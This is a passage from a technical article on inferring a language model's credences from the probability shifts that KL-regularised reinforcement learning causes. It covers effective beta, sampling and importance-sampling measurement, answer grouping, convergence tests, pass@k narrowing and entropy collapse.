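Even if a run used the textbook objective and the developer knows β, the effective beta can differ from β. The effective beta is the value that makes the formula fit the final policy.

#### Replacing the reference model

Training to convergence multiplies an answer's probability by e^(c/β), up to rescaling. If the developer then makes the tuned model the new reference and trains to convergence again, the factor applies a second time. After k converged stages, the total factor is e^(kc/β), so the effective beta relative to the original model is β/k.

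With a credence of 0.7, a starting probability of 50% and β = 0.2, the policy's probability reaches 88% after one stage and 98.2% after two. Comparing the 98.2% with the original model and using β = 0.2 would give a credence of 0.9. After three stages, the same method would give 1.1, which is impossible. Using 0.2/k, where k is the number of stages, gives 0.7 each time. Anyone who has the reference model from the last stage can compare the policy with that instead and use β unchanged.

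R1-Zero's 10,400 steps make up 26 stages of 400 steps each. If every stage had converged, the effective beta relative to the original model would be about 0.00004, but there is no evidence that they all did. Dividing beta by the number of stages, k, also gives the wrong credence under GRPO's penalty. In groups of two, a credence of 0.7 leads to a policy of 81% after the first stage and 93% after the second. Inverting the 93% with the groups-of-two formula and the halved β of 0.1 gives a credence of 0.85 instead of 0.7.

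Huang and colleagues show why developers replace the reference. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B until its accuracy on AIME problems was about to fall, made that version the new reference, and continued training with different penalty strengths (β). With β at 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, accuracy improved briefly at best and then fell, although the training reward kept rising in runs without a penalty. With β = 1, accuracy stayed flat. Penalising distance from the original base model made performance deteriorate quickly.

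They also found that a larger β reduced KL(π, q) sharply but KL(q, π) much less. The policy was still dropping outputs that the reference model would have given. This is a problem for inversion, which requires the log-ratios of rarely sampled outputs.

#### Adding an entropy bonus

Some developers reward the policy for staying random by adding α times its entropy to the objective. Entropy is highest when every option is equally likely, so the bonus acts as a second KL penalty with a uniform reference model. The best policy becomes

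π(a) ∝ q(a)^(β/(α + β))·e^(c(a)/(α + β)).

The effective beta is α + β, and the effective reference model is a flattened version of the original. For two answers, the inversion becomes

c = 1/2 + ½[(α + β) logit π − β logit q].

If the policy gives an answer 90% probability, the reference model gave it 60%, and α and β are both 0.1, the credence is 0.70. Ignoring the entropy bonus would give 0.59. With no KL penalty, α takes the place of β, and the reference model's probabilities drop out of the formula.

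This is exact only when the policy chooses directly among the answers. When a model writes out its reasoning, the bonus favours a uniform distribution over texts, which gives an advantage to answers that many different texts can reach.

#### Stopping early

Training without a penalty can still have an effective beta if it stops before the policy reaches certainty. The clearest case is idealised natural-gradient training, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities instead of the network's weights. Each step then acts like a complete stage of training with the previous policy as the reference and a β of 1/η, where η is the step size. By the rule for repeated stages, T steps give an effective beta of

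1/(ηT).

Fifty steps of size 0.1 are therefore equivalent to β = 0.2, and a hundred steps to β = 0.1.

Ordinary policy gradients, which are closer to what developers use, don't preserve this form. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* shows why. In its theorem, the log of the ratio between the probabilities of two answers, i and j, changes at the rate

π(i)·advantage(i) − π(j)·advantage(j),

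where an advantage is an expected reward minus the policy's average. Under natural gradients, the rate would be the difference between the advantages alone. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* describes the change in its abstract as linear in the reward difference, which leaves out the probabilities in front.

Those probabilities make the result depend on where an answer started. Suppose three questions each have two answers, the credence in the first answer is 0.7 in every case, and training stops when a policy that started at 50% has reached 88%. Solving the equation for the three starting points gives:

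| Starting probability | Final probability | Credence recovered with β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38% | 0.67 |
| 50% | 88% | 0.70 |
| 90% | 95% | 0.57 |

No single β would return 0.7 for all three. With more than two answers, training can even push apart the probabilities of two answers with the same credence. If their advantages are equal and positive, the initially more common answer gains probability faster.

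Clipping also affects how certain the model becomes. Hao and colleagues derived how much one GRPO update without a KL penalty changes the entropy at each token. The change depends on the advantage, the token's probability, the entropy at that point and whether clipping blocks the update. Raising the upper clipping limit allows more updates that favour rare tokens in correct outputs, which slows or reverses the fall in entropy. Reducing the lower limit allows more updates against rare tokens in incorrect outputs, which speeds up the fall. Two runs with the same reward and no penalty can therefore end with very different degrees of certainty if their clipping limits differ, so the step size and the number of steps are not enough to calculate an effective beta.

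### Fitting beta to labelled questions

If the configuration does not determine the effective beta, a developer can estimate it from questions with known answers. For two answers, the inversion gives 1/2 + (β/2)Δ as the probability that A is right, where Δ is logit π − logit q. The developer measures Δ on each question, records whether A was right, and chooses the β that minimizes the squared error.

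For example, suppose A is right on 70% of the questions where Δ is 2, and on 80% of an equal number where Δ is 4. The first group alone gives β = 0.2, and the second gives β = 0.15. The best single value for both groups is 0.16, which predicts 66% and 82%.

Estimating β takes a fair number of labels. With 100 questions at Δ = 2 and a success rate of 70%, the standard error of β is about 0.05. At Δ = 4, that uncertainty would put the credence between about 0.81 and 0.99. With 1,000 questions, the standard error falls to about 0.015.

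Fitting β to labelled answers can correct for several problems at once. If every stage converged, the fitted value corrects for replaced reference models, even if nobody knows how many there were, and for a checker that makes mistakes at the same rate on every answer. But fitting changes the justification for the inversion. The original argument was that the reward and the penalty determine the final policy, so one can calculate the credence from a known β without any labels. With a fitted β, the log-ratio is just a score that tends to be higher for correct answers, and the labels determine how to convert it into a probability. This is calibration with one free parameter, much like temperature scaling, a standard method that divides a model's scores by one constant chosen on labelled examples. A good fit therefore does not show that the policy reached the optimum or that the fitted value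 is related to the penalty.

Fitting one parameter also cannot correct a formula with the wrong shape. Suppose large-group GRPO trained a model with β = 0.2 from an even start, and a developer fits the textbook formula to questions where the true credence is 0.6. With the fitted β of 0.11, the formula is right for those questions, but it returns 0.66 when the true credence is 0.7 and 0.74 when it is 0.9. The GRPO formula, with the same number of free parameters, would be right in all three cases. A developer can detect this kind of mismatch by using labelled questions that cover a wide range of log-ratios and starting probabilities, keeping some of them out of the fit, and comparing the formulas on those.

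## Measuring the probability of an answer before and after training

Every version of the inversion needs two measurements, π(a) from the tuned model and q(a) from the reference model. The most direct way to get them is to ask both models the same question many times and count the answers.

### Getting the right reference model

q(a) has to come from the exact checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) that the KL penalty compared the policy with. This is often not the pretrained model. According to *Tulu 3* (2024), the Tülu 3 team first trained a model to imitate example responses, then used DPO, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse responses, and only then applied RLVR. The reference model for the RLVR stage is therefore the DPO checkpoint. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists the DPO and final checkpoints of the 8-billion-parameter version among models that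 anyone can download. The team tried two DPO models as starting points at this size, so it is worth confirming that the published one started the final run.

The inversion also needs β on the usual scale, where a correct answer gets a reward of 1. *Tulu 3* used a reward of 10, with β = 0.05 for the 8-billion-parameter model, so dividing both by 10 gives a β of 0.005. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the paper gives β as 0.07 in one place and 0.7 in another, so the rescaled value could be 0.007 or 0.07.

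Other open models lack something the inversion needs. Olmo 3 also comes with intermediate checkpoints, but *Olmo 3* (2025) explains that the team removed the KL penalty, so there is no configured β. The number of training steps can't provide an estimate for its RL-Zero series either, because *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) could establish only that the final checkpoint came after step 1,900. For DeepSeek's R1-Zero, the penalty in the last 400 steps compared the policy with the version from step 10,000, not with the base model. *BODHI* (2026) notes that popular vendors do not release intermediate checkpoints from this part of training, so its team trained most of its own.

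A published base model may not be the checkpoint that fine-tuning started from. *Coopshift* (2026) reports that the fine-tuned version of SmolLM2, a small open model, is listed as trained from a version with an 8,000-token context, which is not the published base model.

#### Models behind an interface

Many companies let users query a model without downloading it. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), an archived guide, describes an option that returns the log-probability of each output token and of up to five likely alternatives at each position. Bump.sh's *Create chat completion*, a copy of OpenAI's interface description, lists a limit of 20 alternatives. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, support for such options can differ between models, particularly newer reasoning models.

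If the model answers "yes" or "no" immediately, such a list may be enough to measure π(a). If it reasons first, the list covers only one chain of reasoning and leaves out every unlikely token. A user can still estimate π(a) by sampling many outputs and counting the answers. Neither method gives q(a) unless the company also offers the reference model.

### Sampling and counting

With both models available, the procedure has four steps:

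1. Give both models the question in the format that training used.
2. Sample the same number of outputs from each at temperature 1, with no restriction on which tokens the model can pick and with the same length limit as in training.
3. Extract the final answer from each output and group equivalent answers.
4. Divide the number of outputs in each group by the total.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) use nearly the same procedure to study calibration, and find that reinforcement learning often damages it. They sample 50 responses per question at temperature 1. For short or step-by-step mathematical answers, a program extracts the final answer and standardises its form. For most other answers, a second language model extracts and groups them.

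The prompt format can greatly change a model's answers. On a set of mathematics questions, the Tülu 3 team replaced the worked examples in the prompt with instructions to reason and a required answer format. This raised the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B from 21.2% to 54.7% but lowered that of an older Tülu model from 18.6% to 14.5%. If a prompt affected the tuned model and the reference model this differently, it would change the log-ratios, and the inversion would count that change as an effect of training.

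DeepSeek sampled at temperature 1 while training R1-Zero, but developers often evaluate models at other temperatures. *Guided-RLVR* (2026), for example, trains at 1.0 and evaluates at 0.7. For one-token answers, sampling both models at temperature 0.7 would give an estimate of 0.79 for a credence of 0.7. The error is harder to predict for answers that follow reasoning, because the temperature also changes which chains of reasoning the model produces.

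An output cut off by the length limit has no final answer. R1-Zero's outputs could be up to 32,768 tokens long until training step 8,200, and up to 65,536 after that. A shorter limit would remove the answers that take the most reasoning to reach, and probably more of them from the tuned model, whose outputs grew longer during training.

### Adding up the chains of reasoning

The same answer can follow many different chains of reasoning. If z is a chain, the answer's total probability is

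π(a) = Σ π(z)π(a given z),

where the sum runs over every chain the model could write. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) uses this sum as its measure of confidence in a final answer and points out that it has to be approximated. Sampling whole outputs does this automatically, because each output contains a randomly chosen chain and the answer that followed it.

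The probability that the model gives an answer without reasoning is a different quantity from the probability that it gives that answer after reasoning, as *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) makes explicit. Training rewarded answers that came after reasoning, so the measurement should count those answers.

The exponential formula still holds for the total probability if an answer's chance of being correct doesn't depend on the chain. But some chains deserve more confidence than others. Suppose half of the reference model's outputs that end in answer A recall a relevant fact and are right 90% of the time, while the other half guess and are right 30% of the time. With β = 0.2, training multiplies the first half by e^(0.9/0.2) = 90.0 and the second by e^(0.3/0.2) = 4.5, before rescaling. If we know the constant β ln Z, the inversion returns

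β ln(average of e^(c/β)) = 0.2 × ln 47.2 = 0.77.

The ordinary average is 0.60, but the result is closer to 0.9 because the more reliable chains gain much more probability. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) describes how this kind of average approaches the ordinary mean as β grows and the maximum as β approaches zero. In this example, it is 0.64 at β = 1 and 0.89 at β = 0.02.

After training, 95% of the model's outputs ending in A use the reliable kind of chain, so they are right 87% of the time. The 0.77 therefore doesn't match the tuned model's accuracy on those outputs either.

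Finding the constant by making the credences add to 1 changes the result again. Suppose there is only one other answer, B, and it follows both kinds of chain equally often. B's credences are then 0.1 and 0.7, and its exponential average is 0.57. The two averages are each 0.17 above the ordinary means of 0.60 and 0.40, so the errors cancel and the two-answer formula returns 0.60. If B follows only the guessing chains, its credence is 0.7 and the formula returns 0.54 for A. The answer counts are not enough to tell these cases apart.

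### How rare an answer can be

A thousand samples will usually contain no example of an answer with a probability far below 0.001. If the reference model gives the answer fairly often, they can therefore show a fall in its log-probability of only about ln 1,000, or 7 nats. The inversion may need much more than that, because a difference of 0.5 between two credences corresponds to 0.5/β nats. The following table assumes two answers that start out equally likely:

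| β | Nats for a credence gap of 0.5 | Odds between the answers | Largest credence gap that 1,000 samples can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 12 to 1 | Any |
| 0.1 | 5 | 150 to 1 | 0.69 |
| 0.04 | 12.5 | 270,000 to 1 | 0.28 |
| 0.005 | 100 | 10^43 to 1 | 0.035 |
| 0.001 | 500 | 10^217 to 1 | 0.007 |

Taking more samples helps very little, because the range of log-probabilities they can measure grows only with the logarithm of their number. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) analysed 4,096 outputs for each of 30 competition problems, which is a lot for this research, but that covers only ln 4,096, or 8.3 nats. A million outputs would cover 13.8. GRPO's formula produces less extreme probabilities, which are easier to measure by sampling. In the earlier example with β = 0.001 and a credence of 0.7, the less likely answer appeared about once in 3,000 attempts, so 4,096 outputs would probably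 include it.

If B is absent from 1,000 outputs, its probability is below about 0.003 with 95% confidence. If A and B were equally likely before training, the credence in A is then at least 0.79 for β = 0.1, but only at least 0.503 for β = 0.001. Adding half a count to each answer avoids taking the logarithm of zero, but the result would mostly reflect the number of samples. With β = 0.1 and B still absent, A would get a credence of 0.88 after 1,000 samples and 0.995 after 10,000.

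### Calculating probabilities instead of counting

Anyone with a model's weights can calculate the probability of a given text without generating it. The quickest way to estimate π(a) is to take one chain of reasoning and calculate the probability of each answer after it. This estimate is poor because the chain has usually determined the answer already.

*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) shows an extreme version of the problem in models that take both images and text. The models answered 200 visual mathematics questions, then reasoned and answered again with their earlier text still in view. The log-probability of the first answer was clearly below zero, but it moved close to zero, a probability near 1, after one more round. After a chain that leads to A, A's log-ratio is therefore close to zero, and the other answers' log-ratios reflect how each model departs from its own reasoning rather than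 how far training moved the answers.

#### Averaging over many chains

A better method is to sample many chains, calculate the probability of answer a after each one, and take the average. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, use this average to train models without a checker. They prove that their method gives the same expected training signal as checking sampled answers, and that the signal's variance is no higher because the method doesn't sample the answer. For the inversion, the chains must come from the tuned model when measuring π(a) and from the reference model when measuring q(a).

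The result is exact only for a single way of writing the answer. As Zhou and colleagues note, 8/5 and 1.6 are the same number, so the probability of one is only part of the answer's total probability. Where the chain ends also matters, because a tokenizer can combine a character with whatever follows it. Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by ending each chain just before the closing bracket of the tag that introduces the answer.

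Averaging over sampled chains helps little when a rare answer depends on rare chains. Suppose B has a probability of 0.0005, nearly all of it from chains that argue for B. A sample of 1,000 chains has a 61% chance of including none of these. The average might then be 0.000001, which is the chance that the model answers B after a chain that argues for A. With β = 0.1 and an even start, this would raise the recovered credence in A from 0.88 to 1.19. The average is correct over many repetitions of the experiment, but a typical experiment greatly underestimates the probability of B.

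#### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws outputs from a distribution in which the rare answer is more common, then weights them to correct for the change. Here the reference model can provide that distribution. Take its outputs that end in a, and calculate each output's probability under both models. By the definition of π(a) and q(a),

average of π(output)/q(output) = π(a)/q(a).

If correctness depends only on the final answer, every output ending in answer a has the same ratio at the exact optimum, so a single output would be enough to measure a log-ratio of −500 nats. A ratio that small could not be estimated in practice by counting sampled answers.

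Real ratios vary between outputs, and a few very large ones can dominate the average. If the log-ratios are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 nats, a sample of 100 outputs will typically miss the largest ratios and underestimate the logarithm of the average by four or five nats. In the two-answer formula, this error would change the credence by about 0.45 at β = 0.2 but only about 0.002 at β = 0.001. Importance sampling is therefore most useful when β is too small for counting to work.

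Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025) face a similar problem in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* when they estimate β ln Z for a question with a fixed answer key. They sample eight outputs from the reference model and take β times the logarithm of the average of e^(reward/β). If the model is right 10% of the time, 43% of these sets of eight contain no correct output and give an estimate of 0. The true value is 0.25 at β = 0.5 and 0.998 at β = 0.001. They use β = 0.5 for this estimate because it is smoother, but β = 0.001 in the training that follows. They show that the bias shrinks quickly with more samples as long as the reference model sometimes succeeds.

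Calculating the ratio for each output also helps when chains have different credences. In the example with chains at 0.9 and 0.3, averaging the ratios gives a credence of 0.77, but averaging their logarithms, multiplying by β and adding the constant gives the ordinary mean of 0.60. This works only if the model follows the formula for each whole output, which is a stricter condition than following it for each answer.

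There is direct evidence that importance sampling works for rare outputs, but it comes from a different setting. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimated how often a randomly chosen input makes a small model rank a particular token as the most likely next one. Importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolating from the model's internal activity, and both were better than plain sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies the same problem for probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Neither paper involves long chains of reasoning, where the ratios can vary much more.

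### From counting errors to credence errors

With K answers, an error in one log-ratio also changes the mean log-ratio, so the error enters the credence multiplied by β(1 − 1/K) rather than β. With two answers, an error in logit π or logit q is multiplied by β/2.

Suppose β = 0.2, and we take 200 samples from each model. The reference model gives A 100 times and B 100 times. The tuned model gives A 176 times and B 24 times. Then logit π is ln(176/24) = 1.99, logit q is 0, and the credence in A is

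0.5 + 0.1 × 1.99 = 0.70.

The standard error of a logit is approximately the square root of the sum of 1 over each count. This is √(1/176 + 1/24) = 0.22 for the tuned model and √(1/100 + 1/100) = 0.14 for the reference model. The standard error of their difference is √(0.22² + 0.14²) = 0.26. Multiplying this by 0.1 gives a standard error of 0.026 for the credence, so its 95% range is about 0.65 to 0.75. With the 50 samples that Nakkiran and colleagues used, the standard error would be twice as large.

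Most of the error comes from the 24 B answers. At β = 0.1, a credence of 0.7 would leave only about four B answers in 200. The estimate of the logit would be much less certain, but the smaller β would compensate, so the standard error of the credence would still be about 0.03. The sample would also have a 3% chance of containing no B answers. At β = 0.04, B would appear about once in 22,000 outputs, so 200 samples would almost certainly contain none.

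### Grouping the answers

Drawing more samples doesn't correct mistakes in extracting and grouping the answers. The Tülu 3 team found that models often ignored the required format even after seeing examples of it. Looking for the answer in three ways instead of one sometimes raised scores on a mathematics test by up to 10 percentage points. For another test, the team used SymPy, an algebra program, to check whether two differently written answers were mathematically equal.

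The table shows how several mistakes would affect the example with a credence of 0.7 in A, β = 0.2 and an even start between A and B:

| Mistake | Recovered credence in A |
|---|---|
| None | 0.70 |
| Missing half of the reference model's A answers | 0.77 |
| Missing half of the tuned model's A answers | 0.63 |
| Treating two ways of writing A as separate answers | 0.47 for each |
| Counting refusals as B, if the reference model refuses 10% of the time | 0.72 |

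If the program misses half of the A answers in both samples, the errors cancel. But right-or-wrong training teaches a model to use the format that the checker can read, so a strict program is likely to miss more answers from the reference model. This does no harm if it misses A and B equally often, but if A is a fraction with several common forms and B is a whole number, it will probably miss A more often and make the credence in A too high.

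Splitting A into two forms leaves their log-ratios unchanged but makes the formula divide a total credence of 1 among three answers instead of two. Adding the two recovered credences gives 0.93, which doesn't fix this. The forms have to be merged before the logarithm is taken. Paraphrases cause the same problem in questions with verbal answers, where "Paris" and "the capital is Paris" should count as one answer.

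Merging answers that are actually different also causes errors. Take the earlier example with credences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If a language model wrongly groups the second and third answers, the two-answer formula gives the first a credence of 0.68 instead of 0.6, because the merged group's log-ratio reflects a kind of average of 0.3 and 0.1 rather than their sum. Putting all unlisted answers into a single "other" group causes the same error. It is better to leave them out and estimate s, the total credence of the listed answers, separately.

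Refusals are easier to deal with because "I don't know" earns no reward. They can be left out of both samples or used to fix the constant, as an answer with a credence of 0. If the reference model refuses 10% of the time in this example, training should reduce that to about 0.6%, so 200 samples would contain only one or two refusals. If training penalized unfinished outputs, treating them as answers with a credence of 0 would give the wrong constant. Tülu 3, for example, gave them a reward of −10, which is −1 on the usual scale.

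## Testing whether training ended where the formula says

The inversion always returns a set of credences from π(a), q(a) and β, even if training stopped long before the optimum. Four tests can reveal that training stopped too soon. If a run fails any of them, its recovered credences are unreliable, either because training stopped short of the optimum or because the formula, the value of β or the measurements are wrong. A run can pass all four without having reached the optimum.

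### Four tests

#### Range

A credence has to lie between 0 and 1, so with two answers the formula allows training to change an answer's log-odds by at most 1/β. At β = 0.2 the limit is 5 nats, which would raise an answer from 50% to 99.3%. If the tuned model gives that answer 99.9% of the time, the change is 6.9 nats and the inversion returns a credence of 1.19.

GRPO's formula would not explain this result, because from the same starting point it allows at most 99.0% with large groups and 91% with groups of two. More likely, the effective beta is below 0.2, perhaps because the developer replaced the reference model during training.

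At β = 0.001 the limit is 1,000 nats, so almost any run will pass. A stricter limit applies to whole outputs on a question with a fixed answer key. Dymetman shows that, however small β is, KL(π, q) at the optimum stays below −ln A, where A is the reference model's success rate. If the reference model is right 10% of the time, the limit is 2.3 nats. If the tuned model differed from the reference model by an average of 0.01 nats per token, the difference over 8,000 tokens would be 80 nats, so training would have changed a great deal besides the chance of being right.

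#### Compression

The shift can also be too small. If β = 0.001 and a model that started at even odds now gives one answer 99% of the time, the formula recovers a credence of 0.502 in that answer. Taken literally, that credence means the model has almost no idea whether its usual answer is right.

A credence of 0.51 would produce odds of about 500 million to 1 at the textbook optimum, so a policy that still gives the second answer 1% of the time could be at the optimum only if the two credences were almost exactly equal. That might happen on one question, but it is hard to believe of most questions in a large set. It is much more likely that training stopped far from the optimum. GRPO's formula also gives a credence close to one half for such a policy, 0.502 for large groups and 0.525 for groups of two.

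A few labelled questions make the test sharper. Suppose 90% of the answers that the model gives with 99% probability are right. The textbook formula then returns 0.9 only if β is 0.17, more than 170 times the configured value.

#### Ratio

On a question with a fixed answer key, every correct output earns a reward of 1, so at the optimum these outputs keep their starting proportions relative to one another. To test this, we can take correct outputs from the reference model, calculate each one's log-ratio and check whether the log-ratios are equal. The test is useful when β is unknown, because the prediction holds at any β under both the textbook formula and GRPO's.

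Suppose the reference model solves a geometry problem with coordinates 30% of the time and with similar triangles 10% of the time, and fails otherwise. At the optimum, coordinates should still be three times as common as similar triangles. Ordinary policy gradients without a penalty would increase this ratio. Solving the equation in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* for these numbers gives 8 to 1 when the success rate reaches 90% and 24 to 1 at 99%. At 24 to 1, with β = 0.2, the inversion would put the credence in coordinates 0.42 above the credence in similar triangles, although both methods always give the right answer.

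A KL penalty opposes this drift, because the method that has gained more than its share incurs a larger penalty. But the penalty restores the original ratio only if it is strong enough and training lasts long enough.

Sampling can also change the ratio. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, give two reasons why training reduces the variety of correct outputs. One is that an output's gain in probability is proportional to its starting probability. This is true at the optimum, but it means only that the probability of every correct output grows by the same factor, which leaves their proportions unchanged.

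Their other reason does explain a change in proportions. Training can reward only sampled outputs, and common outputs are more likely to be sampled. In their simplified model, a correct output that is never sampled counts as wrong. For example, a correct output with a probability of 0.1% has a 61% chance of being absent from 500 samples. If it is absent and β = 0.2, a correct output that does appear becomes 148 times more probable relative to it. The inversion then returns a credence gap of 1 between the two, although both are correct.

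Gai and colleagues propose an extra reward for correct outputs that were rare under the reference model. This reward improved both accuracy and pass@k in their experiments, but it is designed to change the ratio, so anyone inverting such a run would first have to remove its effect.

#### Agreement

Two runs that differ only in β should give the same credences. If the credence is 0.7 and the model starts at even odds, the best policy gives the likelier answer 88% of the time at β = 0.2 and 98.2% at β = 0.1, because halving β doubles the change in log-odds from 2 to 4 nats. If both runs instead end at 95% because they stopped after the same number of steps, the inversion returns 0.79 at β = 0.2 and 0.65 at β = 0.1.

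The test can also detect a wrong formula. In this example, large-group GRPO would end at 94.7% and 98.5%, which the textbook inversion would turn into different credences, 0.79 and 0.71. The test cannot detect an error that affects both runs equally, such as a checker that makes the same mistakes in each. It also requires a second training run with the same starting model and the same questions, and both runs must memorise the questions to the same extent.

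### What the optimum predicts about pass@k

Researchers more often report pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k sampled outputs is correct. If a model's success rate on a question is p, its chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Large values of k therefore reveal rare successes. With 256 attempts, a model with a 1% success rate has a 92% chance of solving the question at least once, and a model with a 0.1% success rate has a 23% chance.

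Many studies find that RLVR raises pass@1, the average accuracy of a single attempt, but lowers pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, when k is large. This drop can happen even when training reaches the optimum. In the example of the ten villages, where "yes" is right for seven, training to the optimum at β = 0.2 raises the share of "yes" answers from 50% to 88%. Pass@1 rises from 50% to 65%, but pass@5 falls from 97% to 84%, because the five attempts are often all "yes". This is ordinary exponential sharpening, and the inversion still recovers the correct credence of 0.7.

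The prediction is different for a training question that the model can recognise. If the answer key is fixed and the reference model's success rate is A, the success rate at the optimum is

A·e^(1/β)/(1 − A + A·e^(1/β)),

which is never below A. Pass@k should therefore not fall at any k. If it does, training missed the optimum for that question.

On a question the model didn't train on, pass@k may also fall because the model believes a wrong answer. If its credence in that answer is 0.9, for example, even perfect training would make the right answer rarer. So to interpret a pass@k result, we need to know whether the model trained on the questions.

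### Narrowing on trained and unseen questions

Yue and colleagues compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. For most of the mathematics tests, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B. The RLVR versions of these models were trained with GRPO on two standard sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH, and rewarded only for correctness. The trained versions solved more problems when given a few attempts at each, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

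The questions in these benchmarks were not in the training set, so wrong credences could explain the result. With repeated sampling, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems from 2024, and the tuned version solved 19 of those 23. The tuned model might have become confident in a wrong answer on the other four.

In one experiment, they did take measurements on the training questions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH and kept another 821 for testing. Each step used 128 questions with eight outputs per question, and they applied no KL penalty.

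| Training step | Pass@1, training questions | Pass@256, training questions | Pass@1, unseen questions | Pass@256, unseen questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Pass@256 on the training questions fell by 2.9 percentage points, or 58 questions, so the success rate must have fallen on some of them. By step 450, the model had trained on each of these questions about 29 times. Its accuracy on them was 14 points higher than on the unseen questions, which suggests that it was learning many of them individually. The fall in pass@256 is therefore good evidence that training was moving away from the best policy on some questions. Pass@256 fell more on the unseen questions, by 5.2 points, but wrong credences may have contributed there.

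The 42.5% is even stronger evidence, because with fixed answers and no penalty, a policy that maximised the reward would be right every time, and a small β would make almost no difference. The run stopped far short of this. Four of the five other algorithms tested also lowered pass@256 on the training questions, while Reinforce++ raised it from 67.2% to 67.7%, so the narrowing was not peculiar to GRPO.

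Yue and colleagues also added a KL penalty with β = 0.001, which left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. If training had found the optimum, one would expect the penalty to raise pass@128, because penalizing movement away from the reference model should preserve more of its variety.

They also raised the tuned model's temperature until its outputs were as random as the base model's. This improved pass@k slightly, but the base model still scored higher. So training had done more than sharpen all the probabilities as a lower temperature would.

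In their main tests, they sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and excluded the least probable tokens. This limits the tests' usefulness for recovering credences, because the results don't show the models' full probabilities. An answer that disappeared from the samples could still have had a measurable probability at a temperature of 1.

### Entropy collapse

Entropy collapse is the fall of a policy's randomness to near zero. Cui and colleagues (2025) found that a simple equation described the relationship between entropy H and benchmark performance R during training:

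R = b − a·e^H,

where a and b are constants fitted to the results. As entropy falls, performance rises, but it cannot exceed b − a, the value it reaches when entropy is zero. If a run follows this law, it stops improving because it has run out of randomness. The formula behind the inversion assumes a different reason for stopping, which is that the penalty has come to balance the reward.

Entropy normally falls somewhat even when training reaches the optimum. On a question with a fixed key and a small β, the policy should drop nearly all the wrong outputs but keep the reference model's variety among the correct ones. The final answer becomes almost certain while the reasoning still varies. If the reference model reached the answer in many different ways, entropy over whole outputs should therefore level off well above zero.

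Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, studied the causes of entropy collapse by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems. In one experiment, they added an entropy bonus whenever entropy fell below its starting level. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME kept improving and ended higher than in the run without the bonus. The trade-off in Cui and colleagues' law can therefore be avoided, although the law may still describe runs that do nothing to preserve entropy.

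Several settings that do not appear in the inversion affected the final entropy:

- Raising the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 prevented the collapse, and entropy even rose during training.
- Making more updates from each batch of outputs sped up the fall in entropy under the default limits, but sped up the rise under the higher one.
- Training on fewer or more similar problems generally led to lower entropy. A model trained on about 600 problems still performed about as well as one trained on all 17,000.

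Jin and colleagues traced most of the entropy collapse to tokens in outputs that scored above their group's average. Giving these tokens less weight in the update preserved more entropy.

These experiments support the earlier point that clipping limits affect how certain a model becomes. If two runs use the same β and differ only in those limits, at most one set of recovered credences can be right. Unusually high entropy doesn't show that a run reached the optimum either, since a run with the higher clipping limit may be more random than the optimum requires.

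### When beta is very small

Dymetman shows that, for a question with a fixed key, the best policy approaches the filtered model as β approaches zero. The filtered model is the reference model restricted to correct outputs, which it keeps in their original proportions. One might therefore expect a smaller β to bring training closer to this ideal.

In one of his examples, five possible outputs have starting probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and only the first three are correct. The filtered model assigns those three outputs probabilities of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. The optimum is already close to this at β = 0.2, where wrong outputs have a total probability of only 0.7%.

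A real network may be unable to represent the filtered model, and the policy that scores highest on the objective may then be very different from it. Dymetman compares two imperfect policies in the same example. One is correct 93% of the time and keeps the right proportions among the correct outputs. The other is correct 98% of the time but gives the third output 88% of the time. Their KL divergences from the reference model are 0.44 and 1.22. If these were the only two policies available, training with β below about 0.064 would produce the second, less varied one, because its extra 0.05 of reward would outweigh its larger KL penalty.

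#### A model that forgets the first token

Dymetman then trains a tiny model with this limitation. Each output is three tokens chosen from 0, 1 and 2, and it is correct if the first and last tokens are the same. Of the 27 possible outputs, 9 are correct, and the reference model produces a correct one about 35% of the time. The reference model's choice of last token can depend on both earlier tokens, but the choice made by the model in training can depend only on the middle one, so it cannot copy the first token directly.

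It can still earn nearly the full reward by repeating one token three times. Training from the reference model's closest equivalent would ideally preserve all nine correct outputs, but the results were very different:

| β | Entropy (nats) | Most common outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), with the rest spread widely |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%), 020 (1.7%), 010 (0.5%) |
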